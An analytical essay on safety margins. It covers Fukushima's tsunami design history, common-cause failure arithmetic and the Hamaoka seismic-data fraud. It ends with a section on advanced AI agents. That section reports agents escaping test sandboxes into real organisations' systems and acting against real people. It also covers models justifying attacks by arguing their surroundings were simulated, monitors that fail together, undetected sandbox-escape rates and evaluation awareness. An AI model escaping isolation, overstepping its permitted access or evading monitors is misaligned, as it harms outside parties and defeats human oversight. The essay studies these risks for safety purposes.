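A nuclear plant, like a bank, can be ruined very quickly when several protections fail together. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the plant must keep cooling it for months, which normally takes electricity. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake destroyed all six power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The emergency diesel generators started as intended, but about 45 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled nearly all of them. Over the next three days, the three reactors that had been running lost their cooling and their fuel melted.

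### From 3.1 metres to 13

The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), took the first design height from a single tsunami, caused by a 1960 earthquake off Chile. The wave reached 3.122 metres near the future site, and TEPCO used that figure in its licence application. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, object that even today nobody could estimate a flood to the nearest millimetre.

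TEPCO put the seawater pumps 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings at 10 metres, more than three times the design tsunami height. The ground was originally about 30 metres high, but TEPCO cut it down to make it easier to deliver equipment and pump seawater, and to set the reactors closer to bedrock, which reduces shaking. The higher ground would have protected the plant against a danger the designers had barely considered, as deep trusses would have done for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

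Even 10 metres gave less protection than it appears to. If the highest tsunami in 100 years had been 3.1 metres and tsunami heights followed a power law, the chance of one above 10 metres during a plant's 40-year life would be about 4% for an exponent of 2 and 11% for an exponent of 1.

Older records were even more alarming. A catalogue published in 1974 gave a tsunami in 869 one of its highest intensity ratings for Japan and cited 19 studies of it, the earliest from 1868. Japanese researchers later found sediment layers left by large tsunamis around Miyagi, north of the plant, and concluded that such waves had flooded the region about once every thousand years.

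In 2002 TEPCO raised the plant's design tsunami height to 5.7 metres, above the level of the seawater pumps, after applying a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The method divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight segments and based the largest expected earthquake in each on a historical one, which is an example of the Lucretius problem. Acton and Hibbs report in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), neither reviewed the calculation nor updated the plant's licence.

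In 2008 TEPCO ran simulations with larger earthquakes. One set assumed, as a government research body did, that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along that stretch of coast, and gave waves of 8.4 to 10.2 metres. Another, based on research into the tsunami of 869, gave 8.7 to 9.2 metres. According to preliminary results that Acton and Hibbs cite, a 9-metre wave could run up the slope to more than 15 metres. TEPCO doubted the simulations and apparently never carried out the further work it had planned. It told NISA about them on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami. A month earlier, NISA had allowed the oldest reactor to run for another ten years.

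TEPCO also looked for tsunami sediment near the plant and reported finding none. The company had cut down a high cliff at the site, and a seismologist on the investigation committee told *The Wall Street Journal* that there was of course no record of great damage there, because the cliff had stood on the spot.

The tsunami was about 13.1 metres high just before it reached land, more than four times the original design height and more than twice the revised one. Government seismologists had estimated a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi within thirty years. They were right about the place, but the earthquake's magnitude was 9.0, so it released nearly 180 times as much energy as the one they had forecast.

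### Three plants that survived

The tsunami reached three other nuclear plants along about 230 kilometres of coast. Synolakis and Kânoğlu compare them:

| Plant | Design tsunami before 2011 | Tsunami in 2011 | Site level | Outside power lines lost | Emergency generators lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 m | 13 m | 14.8 m | 4 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 m | 13 m | 10–13 m | 6 of 6 | 12 of 13 |
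| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 m | 9 m | 12 m | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 m | 5 m | 8 m | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Onagawa was the closest nuclear plant to the earthquake. In 1968 engineers working for its owner, Tohoku Electric, interviewed local people and estimated a likely maximum water height of about 3 metres, based on the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933. This was almost the same as TEPCO's figure. They also knew of the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, but had no idea how high the water had risen locally in either. They set the site at 14.8 metres, and most of that height was an allowance for what they didn't know.

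The allowance was barely enough. The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by a metre, leaving it less than a metre above the wave. Water still got into the basement of a reactor building through a pump conduit.

The other two plants were lucky as well. Fukushima Daini lost nine of its 12 generators but kept one outside power line. At Tokai Daini, workers finished a wall around the seawater pumps on March 9, two days before the tsunami, but had sealed the pipe openings in only one of the two pump pits. The unsealed pit flooded and the plant lost one of its three generators, while the pumps in the sealed pit kept the other two running. Acton and Hibbs think that without this work the plant would almost certainly have lost all three.

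### Twelve generators and one flood

Nuclear engineers rely on several independent barriers, so that if one fails the next can still stop the accident. At Fukushima Daiichi, cooling depended on outside power lines, then on diesel generators, then on batteries. Losing all three is very unlikely only if they fail independently.

The earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the flood disabled most of the backup generators and batteries. TEPCO had installed these low in the plant buildings, many in basements, to protect them from earthquakes. Acton and Hibbs count 12 generators in service that day. Eleven failed because they needed cooling water and the tsunami had destroyed the seawater pumps. Without those pumps, the plant could not have got rid of its heat even if it had had electricity. The flood also ruined the batteries of two reactors and the distribution equipment needed to connect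 an outside supply. Workers in the dark control rooms hooked up car batteries to read their instruments.

Engineers often describe common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. Let p be the chance that one generator fails when needed, and β the share of those failures whose cause disables all the generators at once. The chance that all n fail is then about

βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

With p = 1% and β = 5%, the first term is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, however many generators the plant has.

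| Generators | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 12 | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 2,000 |

The last ten generators therefore add almost nothing. Separating the generators helps far more. If six are in the basement and six on a hill, and no single event can disable both groups, the chance of losing all 12 falls to about 1 in 4 million. If 5% of the events that disable one group also disable the other, the chance is 1 in 40,000, which is still one-twentieth of the chance when all 12 are kept together. The one generator that survived at Fukushima Daiichi was at unit 6, where the ground was 3 metres higher than at units 1 to 4, and workers used it to power both units 5 and 6.

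The model's accuracy depends on β, which engineers estimate from past cases such as contaminated fuel or a maintenance mistake repeated on every machine. If the record contains no floods, the estimate will be too low. β is also an average over all the occasions when a plant needs its generators. A large offshore earthquake that makes the generators necessary may also cause a wave that destroys them, so β on that occasion could be close to 100%. If waves high enough to flood the site arrive once in a thousand years, the plant will lose its low-lying generators about that often, which is a probability of about 4% over 40 years.

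### Was Fukushima a Black Swan?

Two weeks after the tsunami, Taleb blamed the practice of calculating rare risks. In O'Keefe's *What's next for nuclear power* (2011), a Fortune article, he recalls a 2003 Japanese standard that an accident at a nuclear facility should cause a radiation death less than once in a million years, and says the "nightmare scenario almost happened" eight years later. Taleb also wanted everyone responsible for a miscalculation, including supervisors and academics, to share the loss.

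The accident record supports his distrust of such figures. Acton and Hibbs count two major radiation releases from civilian nuclear plants, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one for every 7,500 years of reactor operation. An international safety group thinks best practice should make such releases about 15 times rarer. If reactors had been that safe, the chance of two or more major releases in 15,000 reactor-years would have been below 1%. But many plants, Chernobyl above all, fell far short of best practice, so the record can't show that the goal is out of reach.

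Acton and Hibbs, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, blame TEPCO and NISA for falling behind other countries. In December 1999 a storm surge flooded two reactors at Blayais in France and cut part of their power. French regulators then ordered a reassessment of flood defences at all 19 of the country's nuclear stations, and the improvements took seven years and cost €110 million. Japanese experts knew about Blayais but did not rigorously re-examine their own plants. TEPCO could have moved its generators uphill, put them in watertight rooms, or found a second way to remove heat.

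Synolakis and Kânoğlu, who study tsunamis, are harsher. They find it inconceivable that plants so close together had different design earthquakes. They also ask why engineers applied a safety factor of 1.5 to ground motion but nothing similar to flood heights, which are much less certain. They estimate that raising the generators 6 metres above the base of the plant would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and probably saved the generators. It seems optimistic to think this would also have saved the reactors, since the flood destroyed the pumps and distribution equipment too.

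Krausmann and Necci, of the European Commission's research centre, study industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards. In *Thinking the unthinkable* (2021), they altogether reject the Black Swan label, which TEPCO and some nuclear experts had applied to the tsunami. They point out that investigators found poor design assumptions and a failure to consider historical records. A commission of the Japanese parliament called the accident a man-made disaster.

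Most of this is compatible with Taleb's objection to trusting a one-in-a-million figure. His critics object to ignoring evidence that the figure was wrong. By his definition, whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer, so the tsunami can hardly have been one for anyone at TEPCO who took the 2008 simulations seriously.

The critics' case is weaker on the size of the wave. The highest estimate from 2008 was 10.2 metres at the shore, but the sea reached about 13 metres. A wall built to that estimate might not have saved the plant, whereas watertight rooms and generators on high ground would have helped against a wave of either size. Acton and Hibbs write only that better practice "might" have predicted the scale of the disaster.

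### What the courts decided

Japanese judges have disagreed about what TEPCO's executives could have foreseen. A citizens' panel forced the prosecution of three of them for negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mostly hospital patients who died during or after the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of two former vice presidents, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, final. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October. The courts did not think the government's earthquake assessment was reliable enough for the executives to have foreseen a tsunami above 10 metres and shut the plant down.

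In a shareholders' suit, the Tokyo District Court reached the opposite conclusion and in July 2022 ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, then about $95 billion. It found the assessment credible and thought watertight buildings could have prevented the disaster. The High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025, again because it did not think the executives had enough reason to expect such a wave.

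An acquittal leaves open whether engineers could have prevented the accident. Shutting down a plant is very expensive, so it is reasonable to require strong evidence before punishing someone for keeping it running. Much weaker evidence is enough to justify sealing a door, because doing so costs little.

The Supreme Court's June 2022 decision that the government owed residents no damages is harder to defend on engineering grounds. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall for the wave it had simulated, and the real wave would have flooded the plant anyway. The one dissenter among the four judges replied that TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight. The majority was probably right about what a company of that time would have built, but a wall designed for one forecast is the kind of protection Taleb warns against.

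### Are industrial accidents ever Black Swans?

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford engineering professor, thinks people in industry and government use the term "black swan" as an excuse for poor planning. Engineers can divide a plant into components, estimate how often each fails, and include the outside events that could make several fail together. *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), a Stanford press release about her research, quotes her as saying that engineers generally use this method because they lack reliable statistics on the whole system.

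An analyst could have roughly estimated the risk at Fukushima without a record of meltdowns. The yearly chance of losing the generators to a tsunami was the yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres times the chance that such a wave would disable them, which was close to one. Taleb would reply that nobody could measure the chance of such a wave, but a very rough guess would have been enough to justify action. Even a wave that comes once in 10,000 years would be a hundred times as frequent as the radiation deaths that the Japanese standard allowed.

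Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, accepts that such calculations do not predict accidents. She recommends using them while also watching for near misses and early signals. Her method still needs a list of things that can go wrong, and she concedes that a few events, such as the emergence of the AIDS virus, could not have been on anyone's list.

Amyotte, Margeson and colleagues go further in *There is no such thing as a black swan process incident*, arguing that warning signs always precede disasters in the process industries, which include oil refining and chemicals. Krausmann and Necci cite two reviews with similar conclusions. Baybutt studied 68 incidents and concluded that all were predictable and preventable. Bridges found no Black Swan among 50 incidents over 25 years, although some people in the industry had used the term for them.

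Amyotte and colleagues discuss the December 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. A petrol tank overflowed, and the vapour drifted across the site and exploded. Two barriers should have prevented the overflow, a level gauge and a separate switch that cut off the supply. Because of poor maintenance, the gauge had stuck and the switch did not work.

The safety engineer Trevor Kletz pointed out that explosions similar to Buncefield had happened in New Jersey in 1983, in France in 1991 and in Italy in 1995, although experts had believed that cold petrol vapour could not explode in the open air. Amyotte and colleagues therefore class Buncefield as something the industry had known and forgotten, much like wind damage to suspension bridges before Tacoma Narrows. That seems right for the explosion itself, but its force is a better example of a surprise. Investigators could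 not at first explain the pressures it produced, and later research suggested that trees and hedges had sped up the flame.

Whether an event counts as a Black Swan depends heavily on who classifies it. In a table that Amyotte and colleagues compiled, two engineers call the 2010 oil-rig disaster in the Gulf of Mexico a Black Swan in a 2012 paper and deny that it was one in 2013. Amyotte and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in knowledge. But if an event can surprise a competent engineer who has not read the right papers, it can be a Black Swan in Taleb's sense. Their own example is a dust detonation, in which the flame travels faster than sound. A quick search suggests that this hardly ever happens in industry, but a thorough one finds laboratory experiments that produced it.

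Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, tries to settle the matter by separating three types:

- events that nobody knew were possible
- events that other people knew about, but not those assessing the risk
- events that the assessors knew about but considered too unlikely to matter

Fukushima probably belongs to the second type for the original designers, if they did not know about the tsunami of 869, and to the third for the managers who set aside the 2008 simulations. Aven separates the types because they call for different measures. Asking outside experts, for example, can help with the second type but not the first.

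For the third type, the amount of evidence behind a low probability matters. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a key contributor, compares heads on a coin toss with a possible terrorist attack, each given a probability of 50%. The first figure rests on solid knowledge and the second may be little more than a guess, but both look the same in a risk calculation.

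Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, object that the wider definition is counterproductive for managing risk, and would reserve the term for events that nobody knew were possible. Krausmann and Necci agree, because a manager who failed to learn from other companies could otherwise call the result a Black Swan. This is a good reason not to use the term in court. But the narrower definition makes the claim that industrial accidents are never Black Swans much weaker, because the claim then means only that some scientist had described the mechanism. An engineer setting a safety margin still needs to protect against all three types.

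An outsider's knowledge of a hazard may do little to prevent an accident. In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey flooded a chemical plant in Texas that stored organic peroxides that catch fire unless they stay cold. The flood cut the plant's main power and its backup generators, the same common-cause failure as at Fukushima six years earlier. The chemicals burned, and 21 people went to hospital. The company's insurer had warned it about flooding, and the area had seen worse floods in 1994 and 2015.

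### Warnings that came to nothing

Reviews such as Baybutt's start from accidents and look back for signs of trouble. They show how often a warning preceded an accident, whereas a manager needs to know how often an accident follows a warning. Suppose that 95% of plants about to have a serious accident show some warning sign, that half of all other plants do too, and that one plant in 1,000 has such an accident each year. A plant with the sign then has a chance of

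(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 0.0019,

or about 1 in 530. Investigators would find an ignored warning after almost every accident, although managers who ignored one would get away with it 529 times out of 530 in any given year.

A fair test would compare the plants that had accidents with similar plants that did not. None of these writers counts the warnings that were not followed by an accident. Amyotte and colleagues ask whether people can recognise warning signs only after an accident, but they refer the question to psychologists and sociologists. Krausmann and Necci admit that weak signals often look like noise.

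The samples are also small. By the rule of three, finding no Black Swans among 68 incidents is compatible with a true share of up to about 4%, or 6% for 50 incidents. Even a few Black Swans could cause much of the damage if they were also the worst accidents.

A flood or earthquake larger than a nuclear plant's design basis is one kind of warning. Besides Fukushima, Acton and Hibbs list four cases: Blayais in 1999, an Indian plant flooded by the 2004 tsunami, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan in 2007 and North Anna in Virginia in 2011. Operators safely shut down the running reactors at all four, so one case in five ended in a meltdown. Acton and Hibbs infer that existing margins are probably enough for most such events. But with only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share that end in a meltdown runs from under 1% to over 70%.

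The fact that five occurred at all is more worrying. International guidance recommends protecting plants against events that occur once in 10,000 years. If all of the world's roughly 200 nuclear sites had met that standard for both floods and earthquakes, fewer than one event beyond a plant's design basis would be expected in 12 years. Many of these plants predate the standard, so their owners had good reason to doubt the design bases.

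A warning can be worth acting on even if nearly all such warnings are false. The French flood improvements cost about €6 million per station. If a disaster like Fukushima costs €100 billion, spending €6 million to prevent one is worthwhile if the chance of it happening during the rest of the plant's life is above about 1 in 17,000. The calculation gets harder when managers face hundreds of warnings with different remedies, which is a reason to prefer remedies that protect against many causes of disaster.

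### Protection that doesn't depend on the cause

The United States had adopted some measures of this kind before 2011 to guard against terrorism. After the September 11 attacks, its regulator required nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site, and the government encouraged Japan to do the same. One American expert told Acton and Hibbs that these measures might have saved the reactors at Fukushima.

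Some plants elsewhere already had general protections too. Sizewell B in England can remove heat through an air-cooled system in a separate building if it loses its seawater supply. The Chinshan plant in Taiwan had nearly the same reactors as Fukushima, but its owner had put two gas turbines 22 metres above sea level and two water reservoirs at 62 metres.

After Fukushima, regulators in the European Union and several neighbouring countries ran stress tests on their nuclear plants. Part of each test covered earthquakes and floods. In another part, the operator had to assume that the plant had lost its power supply and usual cooling, whatever the cause and however unlikely, and show how long the fuel would stay safe. This is closer to checking whether a building would stand if it lost a column than to a bank stress test, which starts from a chosen economic scenario. The tests found that national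 rules generally did not require a backup way to remove heat. Swiss regulators ordered one plant to install a mobile pump system in 2011 and to build a full alternative to its river water supply.

In 2012 the American regulator ordered all plants to keep portable pumps and generators for use when both outside power and the built-in generators fail. The industry set up two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can send more equipment to any plant within about a day. Such equipment helps after a flood, a fire or an attack, but someone has to move it into place and connect it in time. At Fukushima, an explosion at unit 1 destroyed a cable and a hose that workers had laid to unit 2. Acton and Hibbs argue that emergency measures must be ready in advance, well rehearsed and possible with local resources alone. Fuel damage at unit 1 began within three or four hours of the earthquake, too soon for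 help from a depot.

Other changes protect only against a repeat of the last disaster. NISA ordered owners to build seawalls at least 15 metres high around coastal plants, and many plants recalculated their design earthquakes and tsunamis. A seawall does not protect against a fire or a failed pump, and a higher wave can pass over it. Watertight doors are somewhat more widely useful because they keep out water from any source, including a burst pipe.

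Japan replaced NISA with a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2012. The NRA's rules of July 2013 combine both kinds of protection, and existing plants must meet them before they restart. Owners must prepare for a tsunami larger than any on record, which addresses the Lucretius problem. They must also have mobile equipment for cooling the reactors and a backup control centre in case of an attack. Under a law in full force since June 2025, reactors can run for more than 60 years if they spent some of that time shut down, subject to regular reviews of their ageing.

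### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

These rules still depend on honest calculations. Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant is about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large Nankai Trough earthquake. The government had Chubu shut the plant down after Fukushima, and the company applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of its reactors. The applications depended on the design-basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand.

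Chubu told the NRA that it simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* reports that, until about 2018, the company instead produced several groups of 20 and chose the group it preferred, and that it later chose the wave first and then picked 19 others that made that wave look average.

The second method allows much more distortion. Suppose simulated shaking varies around its true average with a standard deviation of 20%. The average of 20 unselected simulations has a typical error of 20/√20, or 4.5%, so choosing the lowest of ten such groups would usually understate the shaking by about 7%. But about one simulation in six would be at least 20% too low, and someone who picks the wave first can take one of these, then choose 19 others that put it near the middle of the group.

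The NRA had found Chubu's ground motion "generally appropriate" in 2023. It received an outside tip in February 2025 and suspended the review in January 2026, two days after Chubu disclosed the problem. According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026), the NRA's staff found the fraud had continued after their investigation began.

Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that in September a committee of outside lawyers found misconduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. The committee could not judge the other 17 because too few documents survived. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) adds that the falsification began by 2012 and that senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021. So the company was manipulating its earthquake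 data before the new rules took effect and throughout the NRA's review.

The committee did not link the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation, but it found that top management had harshly reprimanded the responsible team over the review's slow progress. Both men resigned. Chubu withdrew its applications, though ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that the company intends to reapply after reforming itself. TEPCO's leaders had also promised reform and resigned over falsified records in 2002, nine years before the tsunami.

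Within weeks of the Fukushima accident, Chubu began work on an 18-metre seawall at Hamaoka and planned extra generators 25 metres above sea level. Inspectors could measure the wall, but to check the ground motion they needed simulations that Chubu had left out of its application.

Chubu sent the regulator an improvement plan in November, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). On December 1, Xinhua's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026) cited Japanese media reports that the NRA's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was likely by the end of the year.

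## Advanced AI: setting margins with a short record of failures

Nuclear engineers can draw on about 20,000 reactor-years of experience and on sediment left by tsunamis a thousand years ago. Developers of advanced AI have a few years of experience, and the models they need margins for are often only weeks or months old. Many of these models now work as agents, which take a goal from a person and then plan, write code and operate other software for hours with little supervision. In 2026 several organisations disclosed that agents under test had reached real computer systems outside the test.

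### What record exists

On July 30 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed three such incidents, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each case the model's task was to break into a simulated network, and it was told that it had no internet access. But an internet connection had been left open by mistake in the exercises, which an outside firm had built, and the model got into the systems of a real organisation. A fourth incident, from January, was found in August in transcripts (records of what a model did) that the review had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

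The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had its own incident in July. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and some acted against real people unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions by its model Claude Mythos 5 in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but calls the incident serious.

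*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes two incidents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July, the company's models got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, a research model gained limited internet access by a different route.

These reports can't be combined into a single failure rate. The three incidents of July 30 involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic had reviewed. AISI's rate was nine in 43, or 21%, which is about 5,000 times as high. The tests differed in what the model could reach and what it had to do, and neither rate applies to ordinary office work, such as help with a spreadsheet. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, a sceptical commentary, objects that neither company's models would have hacked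 anything without prompting. It also quotes Anthropic's warning against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

The incidents can at least give a rough idea of how often to expect surprises. Of seven incidents (Anthropic's four, AISI's one and OpenAI's two), four were caused by a connection left open by mistake, and the other three each had a different cause. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will have a new cause is therefore 3/7, or 43%. Classifying the incidents by the model's behaviour would probably give a lower figure, because Anthropic kept finding the same two faults in its own cases. The models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they pursued the task recklessly.

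Anthropic had not anticipated the incidents in its testing before release. But it had described milder forms of both faults in earlier models, and it concluded that the incidents were more severe examples of known failures. AISI had a precedent too. In an earlier test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, it caught a model running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. No damage resulted. Most of the 2026 record therefore looks like larger events of a known kind. That supports the engineers' claim that most Black Swans were foreseeable, though knowing the kind of failure would not have helped a developer who had set a margin from the milder cases.

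### Closing the route and limiting the damage

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all began by restricting their models' internet access. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its hacking tests now run without internet access by default. Testers must verify the isolation before each test and check that the task has a solution. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access among the changes AISI made before resuming its riskiest tests. In October, the technology journalist Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) that OpenAI's most capable models would no longer have internet access during training.

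OpenAI's September incident shows the limits of this kind of repair. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described stronger isolation, but it had a flaw in a different place. After the incident, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the new route in two independent layers.

Removing internet access is a broader remedy than a seawall, because it limits the harm from any fault that needs a connection. But this protection ends when OpenAI's staff use a new model for their work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

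Other measures work regardless of how the trouble starts. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself breaks down. The main delay comes before that decision. In September a monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. The central system would have shortened only the time between deciding to stop the work and stopping it. OpenAI's August rules aim for an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the work. A model could still run for an hour after the monitor flags it, but the rule makes stopping the default.

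OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, before they continue a major training run. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to analyse in advance. A safety case based on a list of things the model might do covers only what is on the list. To cover unforeseen causes, it must argue from limits, such as what the model can reach. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

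| Measure | What it protects against | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Better test set-up and instructions | A repeat of the 2026 incidents | The next cause resembling the last |
| No live internet access | Any harm that needs a connection | Isolation without unknown flaws |
| Fast shutdown | Any behaviour that somebody notices | Detection and a quick decision |
| Safety case | Any hazard that the argument covers | An honest and complete argument |
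| Release review | Faults that show up before release | Tests that predict behaviour in use |

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of its training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. These teams search directly for failure mechanisms that no one has seen yet, and bridge designers have nothing like this. But the search covers only what today's models can find, and the isolation will also have to contain the next generation.

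### What would a safety factor measure?

A structural engineer can state a safety factor because load and strength are both forces. For an AI system, load roughly corresponds to what the model can do, and strength to the level of ability at which the safeguards stop working, but developers have no agreed unit for either.

Legislators have used computing power as a measure of risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is fairly easy to measure, but it describes how the developer made the model rather than what the model can do. Even one company may use two scales. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, depends on compute thresholds. Its older *Preparedness Framework* does not, and may define catastrophic risk differently.

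The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explicitly calls for a safety margin. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on a model's capabilities, and decides which tiers are acceptable. Its margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty: the risk may grow after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, and the safeguards may fail or people may get round them. Hansson gives a similar list of what engineers expect a safety factor to cover. But the code has no equivalent of the Eurocodes' reliability index, so each company decides how large a margin is appropriate.

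Company frameworks mostly express margins as thresholds or in words. OpenAI tightened its security in August when early evidence suggested that its coming model Astra might reach "Critical", the framework's top level for hacking ability. Acting before the evidence is conclusive gives some margin, though of unknown size. In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the same report, it listed errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and warned that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Such wording does not show how much worse things could get before the safeguards failed.

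AISI's research on monitoring offers a more usable scale. Monitors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem before acting. A model that can solve only easy problems without writing anything down has to write out its working on hard ones. AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem each model could solve with no written working, expressed as the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, puts the limit at about 6 minutes for earlier models and about 40 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

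Suppose a developer had designed its monitoring to cope with 12 minutes, a safety factor of 2 over the best earlier model. Astra would have exceeded that limit more than threefold, and the developer would have needed a factor of about 7. The ships passing under the Key Bridge took four decades to grow by a similar proportion. A safety factor for AI would have to cover both the growth in ability from one model to the next and the error in measuring the current one.

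### Do the monitors fail together?

Developers find redundancy easier to add than to evaluate. OpenAI combines isolation, training for good behaviour, filters that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitor as another frontier model that reviews the agent's actions and reasoning. Because developers build the agent and the monitor in similar ways, one weakness could disable both, which would be a common-cause failure.

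Anthropic found some direct evidence of this when it ran its newer monitors on transcripts of the incidents. The monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. But one type, which reads the reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious case, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor from a different company might not solve the problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified attacks with invalid arguments of this kind in simulated replays of the AISI incident, and reported similar results in models from other providers.

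Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, and a fifth of those misses have a cause that defeats every monitor. By the beta-factor formula, two monitors miss 2.6% and five miss 2.0%, whereas five independent monitors would miss one in 100,000. Adding more monitors of the same kind helps little, as with the generators at Fukushima, and adding different kinds of protection helps more. OpenAI's new system starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity instead of its words. A blocked network connection is another kind of protection, and it stays blocked however persuasive a model's arguments are.

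The share of failures common to all layers may also rise when it matters most. An agent that cannot finish its task may try one approach after another, whereas water comes in wherever the ground is low. The agent's harmful attempts that succeed will be the ones that every layer misses.

AISI tested a version of this by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. According to 凤凰网, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. For a newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, the figure was 32%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly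 all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that researchers don't have a good understanding of how well many monitoring techniques work. A developer without a good estimate of how often one monitor fails can hardly estimate how often several fail together.

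### Tests that a model can recognise

Banks can prepare for a stress test if they know the scenario. An AI model, unlike a steel beam in a laboratory, may be able to detect that it is being tested and then behave differently. AISI calls this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in tests and act differently once people rely on it.

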